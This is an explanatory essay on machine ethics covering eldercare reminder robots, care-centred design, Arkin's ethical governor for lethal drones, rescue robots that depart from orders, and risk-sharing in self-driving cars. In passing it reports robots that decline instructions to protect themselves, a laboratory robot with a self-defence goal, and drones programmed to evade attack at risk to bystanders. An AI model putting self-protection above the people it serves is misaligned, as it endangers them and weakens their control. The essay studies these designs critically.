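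The program starts with a principle so permissive that it ranks every action above every other, and then raises the minimum scores until the wrong verdicts disappear. After this first case, it prefers any action that is no more than one point behind on autonomy. The next driver is weaving in and out of his lane with nothing ahead of him, and the ethicist says that the car should take control. The difference is now (0, 2, −2), which the first principle would reject. The program therefore adds an alternative, and one action is now preferable to another if

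Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1),

where Δ is the first action's score on a duty minus the second action's. In words, a car may override its driver for a clear gain in lane-keeping. Otherwise it may not do much worse than the alternative on either duty. Further cases add duties and clauses in the same way.

The program reports a contradiction if an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, for example by saying that a robot should press one patient to take a tablet but not the other. She then has to name a difference she left out, widen the scale so that one patient's harm can count as more serious, or change one of her verdicts. This is useful even if no robot ever applies the result, because it forces people to say what their judgments depend on.

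The Andersons chose this kind of learning, called inductive logic programming, partly because it works with few examples, and ethicists agree on few cases. It also produces readable clauses, so when a robot acts, its designers can find the clause that led to the action and the cases it was learned from. They could not easily do this with many statistical methods.

### A refused tablet, hour by hour

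The program learned that a robot reminding patients about medicine should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. Anderson and Anderson programmed this principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can find a patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and send e-mails.

The overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the medicine could do, and how long it would take for that good to be lost. From this the robot calculates how far each possible action would satisfy or violate its three duties, and it repeats the calculation as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding ranks above not reminding under the principle. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or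 lose considerable benefit.

In an example with invented numbers, a woman's heart tablet is due at 8 am, and missing it does the maximum harm, scored 2, after 8 hours. If the harm grows at a steady rate, the score after *t* hours is 2*t*/8, which is 1 after 4 hours. For simplicity, suppose the tablet has no benefit beyond preventing this harm. Suppose also that another reminder becomes preferable when the score reaches 1, and a report to the doctor when it reaches 1.5, because the report intrudes more on her autonomy.

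At 8 am the robot brings the tablet and she refuses it. The robot waits until noon, when the score reaches 1, and reminds her. If she refuses again, it waits until 2 pm, when the score reaches 1.5, and e-mails the doctor, two hours before the harm would reach its maximum. If the doctor had entered 4 hours instead of 8 as the time to maximum harm, the robot would remind her at 10 am and e-mail the doctor at 11 am. For a mild painkiller with a maximum harm of 1 after 8 hours, the robot would remind her once, at 4 pm, and would never e-mail the doctor.

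This robot is more considerate than one that sounds an alarm every ten minutes. But once the doctor has entered the numbers, anyone could calculate the timetable. The care home could print it at breakfast and ask the woman whether she agreed, and a simple timer could then do the same job. In a task this narrow, an explicit ethical agent can behave exactly like a fixed rule that people approved in advance.

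The timetable also reflects a value judgment about how much harm justifies intruding on the patient's autonomy. That judgment comes from the learned principle, not from the doctor, who estimates only the medical facts. A very independent patient and one who likes being looked after would get the same treatment. Adapting care robots to each patient's values, as Poulsen proposes, would address this, but a care home could also ask each patient what they prefer and change the timer.

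### Many duties at once

The Andersons have a stronger case when a robot has many tasks. They imagine a day for EthEl, a more capable robot in a home for older people. In the morning it leaves its charger to offer residents drinks and carry messages. When a distressed resident asks for a nurse, the duty to prevent harm overrides the robot's other errands. At 10 am a medicine reminder becomes its most important task. Later, when the residents are absorbed in television and the robot's battery is low, it returns to the charger.

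The Andersons' slides, which Internet2 (2017) published, show the scores for such a robot at one moment, when the ethically preferable action is to remind a patient. The robot has six possible actions and seven duties. Three duties (preventing harm, preventing lack of interaction and preventing immobility) score zero for every action, so the table below omits them. The last column, which totals each row, is not part of the Andersons' method.

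| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With equal weights, charging, reminding and seeking a task all score −1, so simple addition leaves them tied. The learned principle selects reminding. Unequal weights could break this tie, but Anderson and Anderson say they proved in earlier work that no fixed set of weights captures how duties interact.

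The slides also list ten things the robot can perceive, including a low battery, a refused medicine and a patient who has not moved for some time. If each is either true or false, there are at most 1,024 combinations, and some of those are impossible. Judging every combination would be tedious for ethicists, so a principle learned from a few cases saves a great deal of work. Still, a computer could list the robot's action for every combination before the robot met a patient, and a nurse could review the worrying ones. The designers have shown that a principle can be a convenient way of writing many rules, but not yet that the robot faces situations nobody could have reviewed.

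Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) went on to build an eldercare robot on these lines, both in simulation and as a physical machine.

### Do ethicists agree with the program?

To test the principles their program had learned, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

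The figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, which is still high for a first test. The Andersons expect to raise agreement by rewording the questions to make the relevant ethical features clearer. That might remove misunderstandings, but it could also steer the ethicists towards the features the program already uses.

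The ethicists disagreed most over whether a health worker should try again after a patient refuses treatment. The Andersons reply that robots are less likely to handle such a sensitive subject, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly on medicine reminders. But the two tasks can overlap, since a second reminder to a woman who has already refused her tablet is also an attempt to change her mind. The Andersons hold that machines should not decide where ethicists genuinely disagree. Under that rule, there is a stronger case for letting a robot remind patients who forget their medicine than for letting it press those who refuse.

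The philosophers Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object to tests of this kind for another reason. The tests cover only a machine's decisions and not the reasoning behind them, they argue, according to an overview of machine ethics by Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019). Arnold and Scheutz would rather verify that the machine's reasoning is predictable and justifiable. The Andersons' method can meet this demand more easily than most, because people can inspect its clauses.

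Inspection does not help if the scores are wrong, though. The Andersons leave time and probability to other parts of the system, which must supply the principle with current scores. Their medicine robot also assumes that the patient is a competent adult. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes research on robots that would give medicine reminders and safety checks to people with mild cognitive impairment, which affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. For these patients, the hardest question may be whether a refusal is a considered choice or the result of confusion, and a principle that assumes competence cannot be used to decide this.

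The Andersons want a consensus of ethicists on the training cases, but a project ethicist supplied the ones for their eldercare robot. Winfield and colleagues recommend that ethicists, users, lawyers and representatives of the public all examine such cases. They would also put any explicitly ethical robot through a probation period, in which people would review all its ethical decisions before anyone relied on it.

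### Robots that predict harm or step into a quarrel

Winfield's laboratory robots simulate the consequences of their possible actions before they move, but they do not weigh autonomy against benefit. The simulation includes another robot that stands in for a person, and if the stand-in is heading for danger, the first robot can move to intercept it. Winfield and colleagues write that, in the later work, people can inspect this reasoning and verify it formally.

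The guard robot succeeded when one stand-in for a person was at risk of falling into a hole, but it sometimes hesitated when two were at risk. A rule to minimise harm gives no reason to choose one equally endangered person over the other, even though saving either is better than saving neither. A programmer might prevent the hesitation by making the robot stick to its first choice.

Some critics say such robots are merely "safety plus" machines, which extend safe behaviour a little further. Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a child absorbed in her phone who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who stops her keeps her safe, but also acts morally by expressing care for another person. They accept that robots have no intentions of their own, but say that the robot carries out its designers' good intentions.

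This is a fair defence of the designers, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that reasons about ethics from any other machine that carries out good intentions, such as a lawn mower with a blade guard. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper made a more limited claim for the robots, which Winfield and colleagues accept. She wrote that since any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration". That is not enough to judge whether to respect a refusal, because a patient may be entitled to say no even when the harm to health is clear.

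Jaeeun Shim, Ronald Arkin and Michael Pettinatti built a robot that watches a patient talk with a healthcare adviser. It contains an ethical governor, a kind of component that Arkin first proposed for military robots. Its sensors detect how loudly the patient speaks, whether the patient gets up to leave, and whether the adviser asks the patient to take a medicine. They tested the robot in four scenarios, called "yelling", "quiet", "stay-in-the-room" and "safety-first", in which it intervened with speech and gestures. In the safety-first scenario, it might warn the adviser that the patient had previously reacted badly to the medicine.

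The mediator has an advantage over a robot that acts alone, because the adviser hears the warning and can still decide what to do. Its weakness is that it can sense little. A patient may speak loudly because he is angry or deaf, and he may stand up to leave because he is upset or needs the toilet. A good human mediator would know the difference, and would often know when to keep quiet.

Winfield and colleagues regard perception as a serious problem for all these machines. A care robot has to notice that someone is at risk and identify the risk, and both can depend on whether the person is frail or a nurse is already in the room. They counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots by 2019, including the Andersons', Winfield's and the mediator, all with very limited ethics and in laboratory conditions. These prototypes show that engineers can get a robot to apply ethical considerations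 that somebody has defined, but not how it would perform during a long night on an understaffed ward.

### Care values in the design

Before she and Robbins criticised the reasons for building artificial moral agents, van Wynsberghe had developed an alternative for care robots. She expects robots to enter the relationship between nurse and patient, when patients are especially vulnerable, so in *Designing Robots for Care* van Wynsberghe (2012) asks designers to examine which values care depends on before they decide what the robot will do. Her method, care-centred value sensitive design, builds these values into the robot and the way people use it, so the robot does not have to reason about them.

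*When Should We Use Care Robots?* argues that no technology is neutral, because a computer system can promote some values and weaken others whatever its users intend. Designers should therefore treat values as requirements, much as they treat reliability, and understand how the people involved in an activity divide roles and responsibilities.

*Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, describes a framework with five components. The designer considers the context (a hospital, a nursing home or a private house), the practice (such as lifting, bathing or feeding), the people involved, and whether the robot will enhance a carer's abilities, assist the carer or replace her. Finally, the designer asks how the robot's design affects four elements of good care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness, responsibility, competence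 and reciprocity (which includes the patient's own part in the relationship).

For the refused tablet, this method might lead to a robot that brings the medicines to the nurse, who then offers them to the patient. The nurse would see the refusal and could ask what was wrong. She would remain responsible for the response, and the patient could explain herself to someone who knew her. The robot would still save the nurse a walk to the pharmacy, and it would not need a score for autonomy or a principle for deciding when to report. The same method could lead to a different design for a woman living alone, because the context and the people are different.

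The two approaches are more alike than the disagreements between the Andersons and van Wynsberghe suggest. The Andersons' robot ends by e-mailing a doctor, so it too depends on a person, and van Wynsberghe's designer has to make many of the judgments that the Andersons ask ethicists to make. The approaches differ mainly in when people make those judgments and in whether the robot or the nurse responds when a patient refuses.

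Van Wynsberghe's approach is attractive because it keeps a human being in the encounter, but it is hardest to follow where the shortage of carers is worst. A robot that hands every refusal to a nurse is of little use when no nurse is on duty. On a night shift, someone still has to decide how long the robot should wait before it wakes anybody. Careful designers could set that delay with each patient in advance, as the timetable for the heart tablet suggests. The method cannot provide more staff, though, and a robot that frees an hour of a nurse's time improves care only if her employer lets her spend that hour with patients.

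Her method has no better evidence behind it than the Andersons' robots do. Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott call it influential, but *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a study of how to design robots for good care, reports that no empirical study was known to have followed it, although many researchers had cited or extended it.

In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) objects that van Wynsberghe's method has remained a theoretical model without practical tools, and tries to turn it into something robot designers can use. Landuyt sees a conflict between the efficiency that engineers aim for and the relationships on which care depends. For example, a robot may deliver every tablet on time but leave a patient with nobody to ask about them.

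*Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of nursing based on compassion. It argues that these robots cannot meet the full ethical conditions of caring, but can be suitable for monitoring, providing information and routine tasks. If this lightens carers' workload, they may have more time for patients. This division of labour works well for lifting and fetching but less well for monitoring, because a monitoring robot has to be set to report some things and not others, and the patient may have her own views about which.

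## Military robots designed to obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin told Robohub that he believes the framework behind his ethical governor could also suit care robots, but his original argument for it was based on how people behave in war.

Soldiers under fire are frightened, angry and exhausted, and some of them break the law of war. A robot feels neither fear nor anger. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it could wait to see whether an approaching man is armed, whereas a soldier might shoot first because waiting could get him killed. Arkin concludes that a robot might comply with the law better than soldiers do. The publisher of his *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) quotes his hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

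Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, so showing that robots would make some mistakes is not enough to refute him. But designers choose whether a robot protects itself. An army that has paid millions for a drone may well program it to evade missiles, even at some risk to people below. Winfield and colleagues describe one laboratory robot, built by Selmer Bringsjord's group, that already has a goal of self-defence. It guards a prisoner of war, and if someone attacks it, it must choose between retaliating and holding back.

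### What soldiers in Iraq told the US Army

Arkin relied on a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team for evidence about soldiers. Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq filled in anonymous questionnaires. The team's main task was to assess mental health and well-being, according to the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The survey was the first in the series to include questions about battlefield ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

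The figures below come from Human Rights First, the Sun Journal and Morgan's *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007).

| View | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| The military should allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
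| The military should allow torture to get important information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that about 10% of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. The Sun Journal adds that the mistreatment included hitting and kicking, and that about a third of the troops had insulted or cursed at civilians. About 62% of soldiers and 66% of Marines knew someone who had been seriously hurt or killed, or had had a casualty in their own team. Morgan reports a link between anger and the mistreatment of civilians.

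That link fits the first half of Arkin's argument. But the team deliberately surveyed units that had seen the most combat, so the percentages don't describe the whole force. The results also depend on what troops chose to admit, and a soldier who says they would tolerate torture may never take part in it.

The survey is much less relevant to the second half of the argument. None of its questions were about robots, and few concerned decisions an autonomous weapon would make. For example, a drone that selects its own targets would not stop soldiers from kicking civilians during a house search. To test Arkin's hypothesis, researchers would need to know how often soldiers and robots attack people unlawfully in similar circumstances, and the survey gives neither rate.

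The Department of Defense responded to the survey with strategies for improving soldiers' ethics training, which it presented to Congress in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Arkin could reply that training does not remove fear, but he would still have to compare his robots with well-trained troops.

### How the ethical governor decides

Arkin borrowed the name "governor" from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. His version sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The program that proposes attacks does not have to contain any legal rules. In Arkin's demonstration, it proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

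The governor checks each proposal against prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders about when troops may use force. The obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement. Rules drawn from the law stay in the system from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two people's permission. Commanders can change the rules of engagement for each mission.

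Let *c* be the system's certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and let *τ* be the minimum certainty that people set before the mission. Once someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, the governor allows an attack only if

*c* ≥ *τ*, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and expected harm ≤ the limit for that target.

The obligation test makes the governor stricter than a list of forbidden targets. If an attack would be lawful but its orders don't require it, the robot holds its fire. If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot should ask friendly troops to take him prisoner.

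The governor limits incidental harm to civilians and buildings according to the target's military importance, which people rate from 1 to 5. It allows no incidental harm at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 or 4, and a high level at 5.

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and predicts the casualties and damage to buildings for each position from which the drone could release it. It then chooses the lawful position with the least predicted harm. If that harm is above the limit, the program repeats the process with a less effective weapon, and it calls off the attack if no available weapon keeps the harm within the limit.

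The program stops at the first acceptable weapon and minimises harm for that weapon alone, whereas a careful commander would want to compare them all. In the demonstration, which used invented figures, a 500-pound bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had only a 20% chance but endangered civilians only within 20 feet. The program may choose the bomb without calculating what the missile would do.

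### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulator. A simulated drone flies along a set route and is allowed to attack enemies inside two marked zones. In one zone it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and its control program proposes an attack.

The governor first records the relevant facts: the target is a group of soldiers inside the permitted zone, the drone has identified them with enough certainty, and they are close to a cultural landmark. It then compares these facts with its prohibitions. One of them, based on the legal protection of cultural property, applies when both parts of this expression are true:

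TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The system classifies a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack, reports the reason, and lets the drone continue its mission.

Many people would approve of the result, but the rule protects the graves, not the mourners. If the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field inside the zone, none of the three prohibitions listed for the demonstration would have stopped an attack. The attack might well be lawful, because enemy soldiers are generally legitimate targets even when grieving. Some human pilots would still hold back, but a governor that enforces only the law would not stop a robot from carrying out a lawful attack.

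In a second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Its orders require it to attack convoys. The governor rejects every release position that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds one that spares both. It allows the attack even though the people in the taxi may die, because the convoy is important enough to justify a low level of civilian harm.

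Both scenarios were entirely simulated, including the drone, the enemy and the blasts. The drone correctly recognised the soldiers and every important building, so the hardest part of the task was largely solved in advance. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. Winfield and colleagues note that the governor had not been tested on real robots. The US Army funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant, but Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when the Pentagon intended to use the system, if ever. The demonstration shows that a program can apply some legal rules to facts it has been given, which is useful but much less than Arkin's hypothesis requires.

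### Telling civilians from fighters

The roboticist Noel Sharkey objects that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Many fighters wear no uniform, and a farmer may carry a rifle to guard his animals. People's legal status can also change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian loses protection while he takes a direct part in the fighting. To recognise these changes, a machine has to interpret people's behaviour as well as their appearance.

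Arkin's design partly addresses the difficulty of identifying targets. A robot that isn't certain enough of its target holds its fire, and it can move to get a better view. Having no fear would help most here, because the robot can go closer than a soldier could. Arkin also believes machines will eventually identify targets accurately enough.

But a threshold helps only if the machine's certainty is justified, and even a fairly accurate machine can make many mistakes where fighters are rare. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, and that a machine classifies 90% of the fighters and 90% of the civilians correctly. It would label 90 fighters and 90 civilians as fighters, so half of the people it would classify as lawful targets would be civilians.

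A soldier with the same error rate would do no better, so the example does not refute Arkin's comparison. It does show why the comparison needs measurements from places like those where the robot will work. Sharkey's objection is very strong for a weapon that hunts insurgents in a town, but weaker for one that attacks warships far out at sea.

The law's proportionality test asks whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage, and better sensors would not settle that. A program can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but someone still has to decide how many deaths destroying a convoy would justify. In Arkin's system, people make much of that judgment in advance by rating the target's importance and setting limits on harm. This leaves the moral role partly with them, but their rating can go out of date, for example if the convoy turns out to be carrying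 wounded men home.

The roboticist George Bekey took Pentagon money for his research in the 1990s and grew uncomfortable with it. In *Robots and Ethics*, he imagines a commander ordering a robot to destroy a house because dangerous enemy soldiers are inside. The robot reaches the house and detects many children there too. It has orders to destroy the house, but it is also programmed to avoid civilian casualties as far as possible. Bekey expects the computer to lock up and the robot to freeze.

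Arkin's governor applies its rules in a fixed order, so it would not freeze. But it would count the children as expected harm unless a specific prohibition covered them. If the commander had rated the soldiers at 5, the limits in the demonstration would let the robot destroy the house, which would be worse for the children than if the robot froze.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Suppose a drone mistakes a stretcher for a rocket launcher and kills the men carrying it. The programmers did not choose the target, and may have warned the army that mistakes were possible. The commander sent the drone out but could not foresee this mistake. Punishing the drone would be pointless. If someone must be responsible for every killing in war, armies should not use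 such a weapon.

Arkin anticipated part of this problem. FoAM's *robot ethics*, a web page that reproduces the abstract of his technical report, mentions a mechanism for telling operators who is ultimately responsible for deploying the robot. The governor also rules out lethal force until someone has accepted responsibility, and it records which rule blocked an attack. If the people in the taxi died, investigators could look up the importance rating, the limit on harm and who set them.

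This seems a good answer for deaths like those in the taxi, where the system worked as designed, but it is less convincing for the stretcher. A commander who has formally accepted responsibility is easy to identify, but blaming him is fair only if he could have foreseen the mistake or was reckless in taking the risk. Formosa and Ryan's proposal to make owners or manufacturers liable by law would help the families get compensation. It would not by itself make anyone guilty of a war crime, because guilt normally depends on what a person knew or intended.

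Accountability among soldiers is also far from perfect. Most of the Marines in the 2006 survey did not say they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person. A drone's records might expose crimes that soldiers would keep quiet about, but a drone can film a battle without choosing whom to kill, so this benefit supports using cameras rather than autonomous weapons.

### Death by a machine's decision

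Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never misidentified anyone and a commander answered for every death. They argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone offends that person's dignity. The machine only detects that certain conditions are met, whereas a soldier can at least recognise the target as a human being and ask himself whether this death is necessary.

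One reply is that war already kills people in ways that show them little respect. A gunner may fire at a map reference without ever seeing whom the shell hits, and a landmine responds only to weight. Another reply is that civilians would probably care more about surviving than about how the decision to fire was made. If Arkin's robots killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did, banning them for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths.

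The comparison with landmines does little for the case for these robots, since many people consider landmines indefensible. The gunner is a better comparison, because he cannot see his victims either, but a person still decided to shell that place at that time and could have decided otherwise. The argument that the robots would save lives is much stronger, but nobody has shown that they would. The dignity objection is a reasonable ground for caution until someone does, though I doubt it could then outweigh a large number of lives.

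### Robots that depart from their orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and Arkin's governor gives a robot a limited ability to do the same by blocking attacks. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built a robot that declines an instruction if it reasons that obeying would harm the robot. Neither design does much to settle what a robot should do after it refuses.

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulate rescue robots that may depart from an assigned task for moral reasons. The US Navy partly funded the work, but the robots carry no weapons. Each scenario is a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. The user orders the robot to rescue one particular victim, though it can carry two people at once. A victim dies unless the robot arrives within 45 time units. The robot can enter a hazard zone, but doing so breaks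 a rule.

The five designs differ in what can make them change their plans. The amoral robot simply carries out its order. The utilitarian robot also stops for other victims within five cells if that raises its utility score:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time.

The deontic robot sticks to its assigned victim but avoids hazards. The utilitarian-deontic robot avoids hazards and stops for other victims. The dutiful robot does the same, but stops at most once, and only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time.

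Suppose the order is to rescue John, and the robot passes four cells from Sheila with no hazard between them. Picking her up adds 50 points, minus 4 for the time it takes, so the score rises by 46 if nobody dies in the meantime. The utilitarian robot goes to Sheila, even if John will die as a result, because it calculates the score only until she is on board. A utilitarian robot that looked further ahead would count John's death too. The tested robot's poor record is partly due to its short foresight, so it is not a fair test of utilitarianism.

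Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested all five designs on the same 1,000 random scenarios, first with a time penalty for entering hazards and then without one. The table shows how often each robot rescued its assigned victim without the penalty.

| Design | Stops for others | Avoids hazards | Protects its assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
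| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful robot kept its commitment to John and still rescued more people on average than the utilitarian-deontic robot, 1.54 per scenario compared with 1.36. Neither robot ever entered a hazard.

However, the deontic robot failed to save its assigned victim in 189 of the 1,000 scenarios because it obeyed the rule about hazards, while the amoral robot reached the victim every time. When each step into a hazard took six units of time instead of one, the deontic robot did better, succeeding in 81.3% of scenarios compared with the amoral robot's 72.6%. Whether the rule saves lives depends on how dangerous the hazards are, and the simulation represents that danger only as lost time.

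None of these robots received a wrongful order. Rescuing John is a good task, and most of the "rebellion" consists of stopping to help somebody else. The dutiful robot's loyalty to its task is a virtue here, but it would be a fault in a robot ordered to kill prisoners. Only a prohibition like the one in Arkin's governor would restrain that robot, and the robot would first have to recognise the people in front of it as prisoners.

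The simulation is more useful for showing what can happen after a refusal. Its design separates prohibitions, the weighing of benefits and loyalty to a task, so engineers can measure the drawbacks of each. It also shows that a robot can reject one step without abandoning its mission. In Bekey's house example, a robot designed this way might refuse to destroy the building but keep watching the soldiers and report the children to its commander. Engineers would have to write new rules for that, because the current ones cover only victims, hazards and rescues.

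Even then, the robot's refusal would depend on the people giving the orders. Arkin's governor lets operators override some constraints, and two people with the right permission can change the rules that come from the law of war. Requiring two people protects against one rogue officer, but not against a chain of command that wants to kill the prisoners.

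## Self-driving cars designed to share out risk

A passenger in a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to take the wheel. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, bases much of the designers' case for expecting these cars to act ethically on this shortage of time. American guidance for highway designers allows drivers 200 to 400 metres to notice something unusual and react to it at 100 km/h, which takes 7 to 14 seconds, while a car at that speed can stop in about three seconds. The person at the wheel may also be looking elsewhere. When volunteers took a partly automated car round a test track, a quarter of them read while it drove, even with a researcher present.

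Goodall acknowledges in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that the guidance covers complicated places such as the approach to a toll booth, so an alert driver could often respond sooner. But many crashes give a few seconds' warning at most, and he expects the computer to stay in control during them.

He also argues that a car divides danger among people throughout an ordinary journey. Driving faster gets the passengers home sooner, at some risk to pedestrians. Human drivers make such choices all the time without thinking of them as ethical, for example when they decide how much room to give a cyclist.

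Traffic law settles only some of the decisions a self-driving car must make. If a branch has fallen across the lane and nothing is coming, a sensible driver crosses the double yellow line to get round it. A car programmed to obey the law would wait until somebody cleared the road. Engineers could add an exception, but they would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" for a computer whose information about its surroundings is never completely certain. Goodall accepts that enough precisely written rules would solve the problem, but thinks current law is nowhere near that standard.

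Designers of risk-sharing cars write one formula for comparing dangers, and the car applies it in every situation. This approach falls between writing a separate rule for each situation and leaving the car to work out its own ethics.

### The 94% figure

Dividing up risk would matter less if self-driving cars hardly ever crashed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the well-known estimate that human error is responsible for 94% of serious crashes in the United States, which seems to imply that cars without human drivers would rarely have one.

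The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page note from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007, researchers investigated 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million nationwide. They normally gave each crash a single "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned this reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%, and could not identify it in the rest.

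NHTSA warned that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. If a driver takes a badly designed bend slightly too fast in the rain, an investigator could record the driver's speed as the critical reason, although a better road might have prevented the crash. The survey may also have missed mechanical faults, because the researchers mainly looked at the outside of vehicles. Even so, a witness who sent Maine's legislature a copy of the note wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents and that no data showed vehicle inspections made roads safer.

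Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises organisations that repeat the 94% figure without the warning. Stanford CIS (2013), a centre at Stanford Law School, traced several figures with similar problems. One is a British figure of 95% from 1980, which counts drivers' errors together with pedestrians' errors, such as stepping out without looking, that replacing the driver would not stop.

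The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if they drove too much like people. AASHTO Journal, a news service for American highway officials, reported that failures to see or notice something accounted for 24% of crashes on their own, and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. Perfect sensors and a computer that cannot tire might prevent those crashes, but the other two-thirds could still happen unless engineers also programmed the cars to avoid other errors, including speeding. The number of lives automation saves therefore depends partly on how its designers trade speed against safety, which is one of the choices Goodall calls ethical.

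Most writers on the subject expect self-driving cars to significantly reduce deaths and injuries. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, cites eleven works for this view. They may be right, but a lower total could hide a rise for one group. Goodall, following the philosopher Patrick Lin, gives the example of a country where road deaths fall overall but more cyclists die, which many people would think unfair.

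### Whom to hit, or how close to pass

Much of the early debate about ethical cars concerned crashes in which somebody must be hurt. It drew on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pulls a switch and sends it towards one. In an interview with the magazine Computer (2021), William Widen traced the problem to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967 and called it an artificial choice between two certain outcomes. In the car version, a designer has to decide whether the car should swerve to save its passengers if swerving will kill bystanders. The Moral Machine website presented such dilemmas to people all over the world.

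Critics of the trolley problem object that real cars never know the outcomes in advance. Goodall describes a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which will probably lead to a worse collision but might avoid one altogether if the bus corrects its course. Its program has to estimate how likely and how bad each result would be, using imperfect sensors. The trolley problem also leaves out what happens before the dilemma. A car that had slowed down ten seconds earlier might never have had to choose.

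Another worry is that debating improbable crashes distracts people from common ones. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), Goodall warns that the trolley problem could marginalise the field if the public came to think it was the only ethical problem. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, cautions against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good. On that view, keeping a safer car off the road until philosophers agree about an improbable crash would lead to avoidable deaths.

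These are good reasons not to spend most of the effort on dilemmas, but there is also a good case for keeping them. Like a laboratory experiment, a simple dilemma isolates one consideration by holding everything else constant. If designers can't say whether a car may kill one bystander to save two passengers, it is hard to see how they could say how much it may endanger the bystander to make the passengers safer. Even rare dilemmas will also occur if people drive enough. Goodall puts American driving at 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, so a dilemma that arose once in every billion kilometres would occur 4,800 times a year, and the cars would do something each time whether or not anyone had thought about it.

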